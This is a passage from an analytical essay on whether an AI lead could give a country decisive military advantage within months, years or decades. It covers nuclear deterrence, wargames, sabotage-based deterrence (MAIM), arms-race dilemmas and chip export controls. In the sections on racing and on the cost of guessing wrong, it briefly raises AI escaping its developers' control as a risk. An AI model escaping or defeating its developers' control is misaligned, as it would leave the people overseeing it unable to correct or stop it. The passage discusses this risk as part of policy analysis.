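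Pimpale also considers a secret build-up. Secrecy would leave the rival less time to respond, but a single spy could expose the build-up, and the leader would gain nothing from it without starting a nuclear war. If the leader built openly, the rival might give in without a fight, but it would have years to prepare. The leader could perhaps hide the purpose of some satellites, but not the thousands of rocket launches needed to put 100,000 interceptors into orbit.

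A country that fears a disarming strike could take precautions that cause a disaster. Missile launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a country that plans to launch on warning could fire in response to a false alarm. Goldstein and Salib expect that a frightened government might let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly stops it. It could take such steps years before its rival had a working first-strike capability, or even if the rival never got one.

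### Months, years or never

A lead of months would be enough only if the leading country already had most of the sensors and weapons for a first strike and lacked just better analysis or hacking. Its rival would also have to remain unaware and take few routine precautions, and its own government would have to stake the country's survival on an untested plan. The only other route is Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which technology advances at least 40 times as fast as normal and factories keep up. AI research might accelerate that much, but building and launching thousands of satellites within months seems very unlikely.

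The leader in AI could become able to disarm a nuclear rival within years if Pimpale is right about costs and construction times, and if the leader stays far enough ahead that its rival doesn't get the same savings. The second condition is currently the weakest part of his argument, because his build-up takes at least two years and the AI lead is three to six months. The lead could grow if AI companies stopped releasing their weights and the leader's AI kept improving itself faster than its rival's.

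Fearon thinks advanced AI is unlikely ever to let a country disarm a nuclear rival, because a rival with well-organised nuclear forces can always make an attacker too uncertain to strike, however good the attacker's AI becomes. His argument doesn't depend on how long the attacker's lead is, which makes it stronger than one based only on the slowness of today's programmes. But it requires the rival to notice new threats and respond to them, and responding can take years, as it did when the Soviet navy made its submarines quieter.

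Fearon's view seems the most likely to be right for the United States, China and Russia, although short periods of greater danger are quite possible. It may not hold for a country with few missiles. The first version of Golden Dome, planned for 2028, is meant to stop a small attack on the United States, and later versions might make North Korea's long-range missiles much less threatening to American cities. Even then, North Korea could destroy much of Seoul, so the United States would have a strong reason not to invade.

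## How strategy changes with the timescale

Nobody knows whether an AI lead will change the military balance in months, years or decades, but governments have to choose policies anyway. RAND has watched people make such choices in a series of exercises called Day After AGI. According to Rich Girven, each is a two-hour discussion about what decision-makers could do if AI developed faster than their usual policies could handle.

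*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants first hear from American intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks the government for help. The participants must advise the president on how to respond.

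Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed that the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. The size of the advantage they expected also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

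Recommendations also varied with what participants worried about most. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down Chinese AI. Those more worried about safety were willing to trade some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Six discussions can't show that beliefs about time caused the recommendations, because people who already favour confrontation may find a short deadline easier to believe. A better test would give similar groups the same crisis with different deadlines.

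### Gradual and abrupt gains

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, explains why the timescale should matter by contrasting two extremes. In Case 1, AI improves gently as countries put more resources into it. In Case 2, it improves abruptly, and a small lead could bring a decisive advantage.

Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one of them permanently behind in AI. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep the two roughly equal, while the lagging country can attack the leader's AI programme or wait. In Case 1, the lagging country has little reason to attack, because it would lose more from the attack than from staying behind. In Case 2, staying behind may seem worse than attacking.

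As an invented example, suppose the weaker country would lose 100 points if it fell under the leader's control. Attacking would lose it 20 points whether or not the attack worked, and would have a 50% chance of stopping the leader. If the country thinks the leader has a 10% chance of gaining control, its expected loss is 10 points if it waits and 25 if it attacks. If it thinks the chance is 60%, its expected loss is 60 points if it waits and 50 if it attacks. Attacking has the lower expected loss once the country puts the chance above 40%.

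A country that expects to have the same choice next year can wait for better evidence. Pruet and colleagues point out that a country is less likely to attack first if it believes it has time to respond.

A third possibility is "spiky" AI that is extraordinary at a few things and ordinary at others. Cyber operations may be an early example of its strengths. A government could then have months to protect its computer networks but many years to protect its submarines.

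Taking each timescale as a premise gives very different policies:

| Policy | If months | If years | If decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for the best model | Tempting, and most dangerous | Useful if factories are ready to exploit it | Worth little by itself |
| Secrecy | Guard model weights and research | Guard designs and production methods | Publish, so that more people learn to use AI |
| Sabotage | Could wipe out a lead | Buys time, but the victim can rebuild | Hardly affects the outcome |
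| Export controls | Help only if they already work | Most useful | Rival builds its own industry |
| Industry | Existing stocks matter most | Often decisive | Matters as part of the whole economy |
| Alliances | Existing bases, networks and forces | Shared production of chips, parts and weapons | Shared markets, standards and training |
| Arms control | Limits on training the strongest models | Limits on weapons that inspectors can count | Gradual rules on how forces use AI |

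### If the delay is months: deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, expect rivals to sabotage any country that tries to dominate the world through AI. They argue that such an attempt would threaten other countries whether it succeeded or ended with the country losing control of its AI. Those countries could respond with anything from covert interference in training to physical attacks on data centres.

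If every country expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, none should attempt one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them. The rest of their strategy is to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists and to strengthen each country's economy and armed forces, including by making AI chips at home.

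The comparison between MAIM and nuclear deterrence has a weakness. A country retaliates with nuclear weapons after an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM it would have to act before the dangerous AI existed, on evidence about software inside a building. It might act too late if it waited until it was sure, or bomb a data centre that was only serving customers if it acted early.

Sabotage may also delay a rival only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. If a short AI lead can be decisive, even a brief delay is valuable, because setting a leader back nine months turns a six-month lead into a three-month deficit. If it takes five years to turn AI into military forces, the victim has plenty of time to recover, and the attacker has risked a war for little benefit.

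History gives some reason to doubt that governments would go through with attacking a rival's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with then, whereas an attack on a Chinese or American data centre today would be an attack on a nuclear power. But covert sabotage is less risky than bombing, so a government may be more willing to try it.

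*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay responding to MAIM, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, and rejects the idea that great powers should control AI by threatening to attack each other.

### Why racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing to superintelligence should oppose the race. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. They accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and find three dangers in racing.

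The first risk is war. If American superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, China would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. China might still not attack, for one of three reasons. It might not understand the stakes, but that contradicts the second premise. The United States might keep the project secret, but it would probably be too large to hide. Or China might believe it could win the race, but then the race would be close and America could lose.

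The second danger is losing control of the AI. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the country that built it. A decisive advantage would require the AI's abilities to grow extremely fast, and Katzke and Futerman think control would be hardest during such growth. Competition would also leave less time for safety work.

The third is that winning could destroy democracy at home. A hurried, secret project in which the public had no say would give whoever controlled the AI enormous power over their own country as well as its rivals.

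The argument against racing is strongest against people who expect a sudden, decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that if military gains were gradual, other countries could develop their own AI and stay roughly level. Racing would then be less dangerous, but the winner would also gain much less.

It is less certain that a race would lead to war. With Chinese models only a few months behind American ones, Beijing may well think it can still win, or at least avoid losing badly. But if export controls worked well enough to convince China that it could never catch up, they would also remove one of its reasons not to attack.

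Another argument against racing is that rivals catch up quickly. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that it makes no sense to give up safety rules permanently for a lead that will soon disappear. This is persuasive if armed forces need years to use a new model. If they could use it within weeks, though, even a short lead might be worth having, and the dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe would be the better reason not to race.

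### The case for an agreed slowdown

Supporters of racing often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather that neither raced and will race only if it expects the other to.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates the prisoner's dilemma with the scores in the first column below. The second column gives invented scores for a trust dilemma, in which racing alone is worse than mutual restraint because of the risk of war or losing control.

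| What happens | One country's score in a prisoner's dilemma | Its score in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 4 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, what a country should do depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to race. If it puts the chance at 20%, holding back scores 3.2 on average and racing scores 2.8. At 50%, holding back scores 2 and racing scores 2.5. With these scores, it should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is below one in three. Inspections could therefore prevent a race by giving each country enough confidence that the other will hold back, without changing what either wants.

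Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might make sense for a country that was certain its rival would race. But they argue that no country can be certain of this, and that a country that decides to race makes its rival more likely to race too. The possible catastrophes they list include preventive war, an AI that escapes control, and the misuse of an obedient one.

Two RAND models are less optimistic. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) describes a game in which the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but both choose sabotage in the simplest version. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the possibility of a first strike makes the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. The other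 model suggests that countries will have reason to speed up until they can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

These models depend on the payoffs their makers choose, so they can't show which game the two governments are playing. They do support Katzke and Futerman's claim that an agreement is much easier if both sides believe that winning could also be a disaster.

Checking compliance might be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and largely separate from the economy. But AI companies now sell access to models close to their best ones, and use similar chips to train models and serve customers. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not which programs it is running. Inspectors would probably need access to commercial sites, records of how companies used their chips,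 and ways to protect trade secrets.

An agreement to slow AI development, with inspections to verify it, would take a long time to negotiate. If advanced AI could become military advantage within months, a crisis would leave almost no time for those negotiations. Governments that want the option of a slowdown would have to develop and test the inspection methods beforehand.

### If the delay is years: chips and factories

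If it takes years to turn AI into military power, having the best model in 2027 does not guarantee having the best forces in 2032. Governments would do better to build up missile stocks, find more than one supplier of motors and batteries, and keep spare production lines. They would also want more chips, because chips affect both how good a country's AI is and how much of it the country can run. A country running a thousand copies of a good model could redesign more weapons at once than a country with a slightly better model but few chips.

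A new chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that controls exports, took effect on 19 November 2026. Chinese companies had been able to rent advanced American chips in foreign data centres without importing them. BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to stop such arrangements from getting round existing restrictions.

Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to data centres that offer "significant" computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying company with its headquarters in the United States. In January, by contrast, the government had loosened its policy on direct sales to China.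 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 chip and less advanced ones.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the company. Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The chip rule could now delay the model until early 2027 or later. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in November and claims that its new design performs as well as models three or four times its size.

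The longer intervals between releases would put Moonshot further behind on average. Suppose each new model starts two months behind the best American one and falls another month behind every month until the next release. The average gap would be five months with six months between releases, and eight months with a year between them. The gap for China as a whole would be smaller, because other Chinese companies release models in between. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

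The value of a nine-month AI lead (L) would depend on the conversion lag. For software that both countries can install in a month, the advantage window would grow from three months to nine, unless the rival found a countermeasure sooner. In the earlier drone example, the United States needed 24 months to field a new model's benefits and China needed nine. With a nine-month American lead, China would still be first, but by six months instead of twelve. Cutting the American conversion lag from 24 months to 18 would gain as much as the extra six months of AI lead, and would not depend on controlling data centres in Malaysia.

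Chips could still give the United States a lasting advantage. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. They expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028. China has abundant electricity, but export controls have limited its supply of chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

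These figures overstate the gap between the two countries' AI because they compare single sites and single companies, and because Chinese developers have also used Nvidia chips. So far, China has kept its best models only a few months behind American ones despite having far fewer chips of its own, partly through distillation and renting computers abroad. American companies and officials are now trying to stop both. If Chinese models are still only three months behind at the end of 2027, the case for chip controls will look much weaker.

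Even a large advantage in computing may be hard to use in an emergency. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how long a government would need to redirect computers to national purposes. A country with fewer chips but closer links between its data centres and its armed forces might be ready first.

Long weapons programmes are another problem. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) is by Generous, Cook and Pruet, who worked at or with Los Alamos. Pruet also co-wrote the OpenAI paper. They write that defence planning has relied on weapons building and scientific progress keeping pace with each other, and they expect AI to speed up scientific progress much more than weapons building. America's first Columbia-class submarine, for example, has been under construction since 2020 and should be finished in 2031, and the class is supposed to serve until late in the century. Even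 a modest change to a nuclear warhead usually takes a decade.

The prediction of protein shapes is evidence that AI can speed up science. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, scientists would have needed until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that an AI system, AlphaFold, achieved within a few years. But a breakthrough in undersea sensing would not threaten submarines until a rival had built the sensors.

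Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, including designs that the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race. It would probably be safer to begin with research and prototypes, and build in quantity only when a real threat appears.

Arms control might be most practical on this timescale. Inspectors can count missile silos, interceptors and satellites. Building enough of them to matter takes years, so countries would have time to notice a violation and respond.

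### If the delay is decades: skills and adoption

Jeffrey Ding's 2025 strategy for RAND applies his argument about diffusion to American policy. He wants a national strategy for spreading AI, under which the government would focus more on whether companies, hospitals and army units have people who can use a good model than on which laboratory has the best one. Many people in national security expect a sprint to AGI that will end within a few years, and Ding thinks they are preparing for the wrong kind of competition.

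Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, made the same point to Pruet and colleagues by saying that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut.

Secrecy and sabotage are of little use over such a long period. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) cites Ding's example of Britain, which tried to stop skilled steam engineers from emigrating during the Industrial Revolution. Many left anyway, and other countries industrialised. Chip controls might similarly delay China for some years while giving it a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Too much secrecy would also slow adoption at home, because engineers learn a technology by using it.

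Allies matter more as markets and partners. Masoud, a student fellow at Georgetown University, wants the United States to share computing power with friendly countries, help them finance data centres and train their officials. Otherwise, those countries may buy Chinese systems and depend on them for decades. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese models' share of worldwide language model use rose from about 3% to 13%, according to RAND figures that Masoud cites. The largest gains were in developing countries and countries close to China.

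This makes the November chip rule more harmful over a long timescale than over a short one. Malaysia and Singapore are the kind of partners Masoud wants to attract, and both now face more paperwork to get American chips. Masoud accepts that export controls can be justified, especially for military uses, but wants the government to combine them with easier access for countries that meet security standards.

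Arms control could also proceed slowly. Governments could agree on rules for autonomous weapons or human control as their forces gained experience, without having to settle everything before the next model came out.

### The cost of guessing wrong

Each premise can lead to an expensive mistake.

| Prepare for | If the answer is months | If the answer is years | If the answer is decades |
|---|---|---|---|
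| Months | Right timing, but a risk of war or loss of control | Excellent models and too few weapons | A wasted crash programme, or a needless war |
| Years | Networks and model weights left exposed | Right timing | Stocks of weapons that become outdated |
| Decades | Little protection when a rival acts | Too few factories and parts | Right timing |

Pruet and colleagues warn that a country could become weaker by spending too much on the wrong path. Some mistakes are easier to correct than others. A government that buys too many chips can stop buying them, and its companies will find a use for most of those it has. If it trains too many engineers, they can work elsewhere. But a government cannot undo a war, and it may never recover control of an AI that it released too soon.

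If a country prepares for AI to bring military advantage within months and it takes decades, the worst result is an attack on a rival that was never close to a decisive advantage. The opposite mistake could be equally bad if the rival could dominate everyone else. The nuclear evidence suggests that a country that maintains its nuclear deterrent is unlikely to be dominated, but serious damage from cyberattacks is much more plausible.

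Even a small chance of rapid change on the shortest timescale can justify better defences without justifying a race. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival could exploit an AI lead within months, at a cost to the country of $2 trillion if it is unprepared. Spending $50 billion on defences that would halve the damage would save $100 billion on average. A crash programme to win the AI race might reduce the damage by the same amount, but if it also added one percentage point to the chance of a war costing $20 trillion, that extra risk would cost $200 billion on average.

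Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman also warn against basing strategy on one forecast. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, sorts the possibilities into eight worlds. It points out that people who put frontier research first assume breakthroughs will build on each other and be hard to copy, while people who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite.

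Masoud, drawing on the essay, argues that such advice depends on assumptions about how fast AI will advance, how easily others can copy it, and what China is trying to achieve. Two possible answers to each question would give eight combinations. If progress is fast and copying is easy, for example, buying more chips brings only a temporary advantage, and the country that adopts AI best will do better. If progress is slower and chips remain scarce, whoever controls the chips has lasting power over everyone else.

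Sullivan and Feldman recommend choosing the most likely scenario and then testing policies against more dangerous ones, according to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university. This is sensible, but an official who thinks a timescale of decades is most likely will probably still treat rapid change as a remote risk and give it a small budget.

### Strategies for more than one answer

Another RAND proposal, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), tries to avoid the choice. It aims to make the United States able to survive the transition to AGI, whatever course it takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Frelinger and Mueller took the idea from developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

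Many of the necessary measures would be useful on any timescale. Faster patching would protect a power company from today's criminals as well as from a future superintelligence. Cheap interceptors would stop ordinary drones too. Moving missile launchers more often would help whether a rival's new satellites arrived in two years or twenty. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, similarly argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a country's AI strategy.

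Rideout would make AI projects harder to sabotage, but MAIM works only if they remain easy to sabotage. In the earlier example, the weaker country's attack had a 50% chance of success, and attacking was worthwhile if the chance of being dominated was above 40%. If stronger defences cut the chance of success to 20%, the country would gain nothing by attacking even if it were certain to be dominated. Stronger defences therefore make a first strike less likely, but they also leave the leader freer to pursue dominance, which Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent.

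Which effect matters more depends on whether dominance is possible. If a rival's nuclear forces can survive anything the leader builds, protecting data centres mostly removes a temptation to attack them. If those forces can't survive, protecting data centres takes away one of the rival's last ways to stop the leader, and the rival might use a more violent one. Rideout is therefore safest if both sides also protect their nuclear forces.

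Rideout is the best starting point of the strategies here, because it can help even if the timescale it assumes is wrong. It could also give governments more time to negotiate a slowdown. But better defences against foreign armies would not necessarily stop an AI that its developers had lost control of, and a rival might mistake a large programme of interceptors and hardened data centres for preparation to attack. Resilience also costs money, so governments would still have to decide which threats were likely enough to pay for.

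### Acting on a belief

A government that believed a rival was about to get a decisive capability could start a crisis long before anyone had one. In the first part of the Two Moonshots exercise, China had announced no breakthrough, and participants were reacting to intelligence about a plan and a 12-month deadline. They had to judge whether the deadline was technically realistic, much as British ministers had to judge German shipbuilding in 1909.

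Pruet and colleagues think a small data centre could produce an important advance that outsiders would have almost no way of seeing. A frightened government would then take little comfort from a lack of evidence or a rival's denial.

Public statements can make the fear worse. Katzke and Futerman note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". They argue that such talk gives China and Russia good reason to worry about their security. Even if an American speaker only wants a larger budget, Chinese officials have to consider that the United States may mean it.

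Predd and colleagues report that participants in the exercises wanted the American government to be able to assess quickly whether a new system gave its owner a lasting advantage. Participants also wanted a better framework for the government to work with AI companies. That would help officials check an American company's claim to have built AGI before acting on it. Checking a Chinese company's claim would be much harder without inspections or direct contact between the two governments. In that case, a mistake about the timescale could do as much damage as a real breakthrough.
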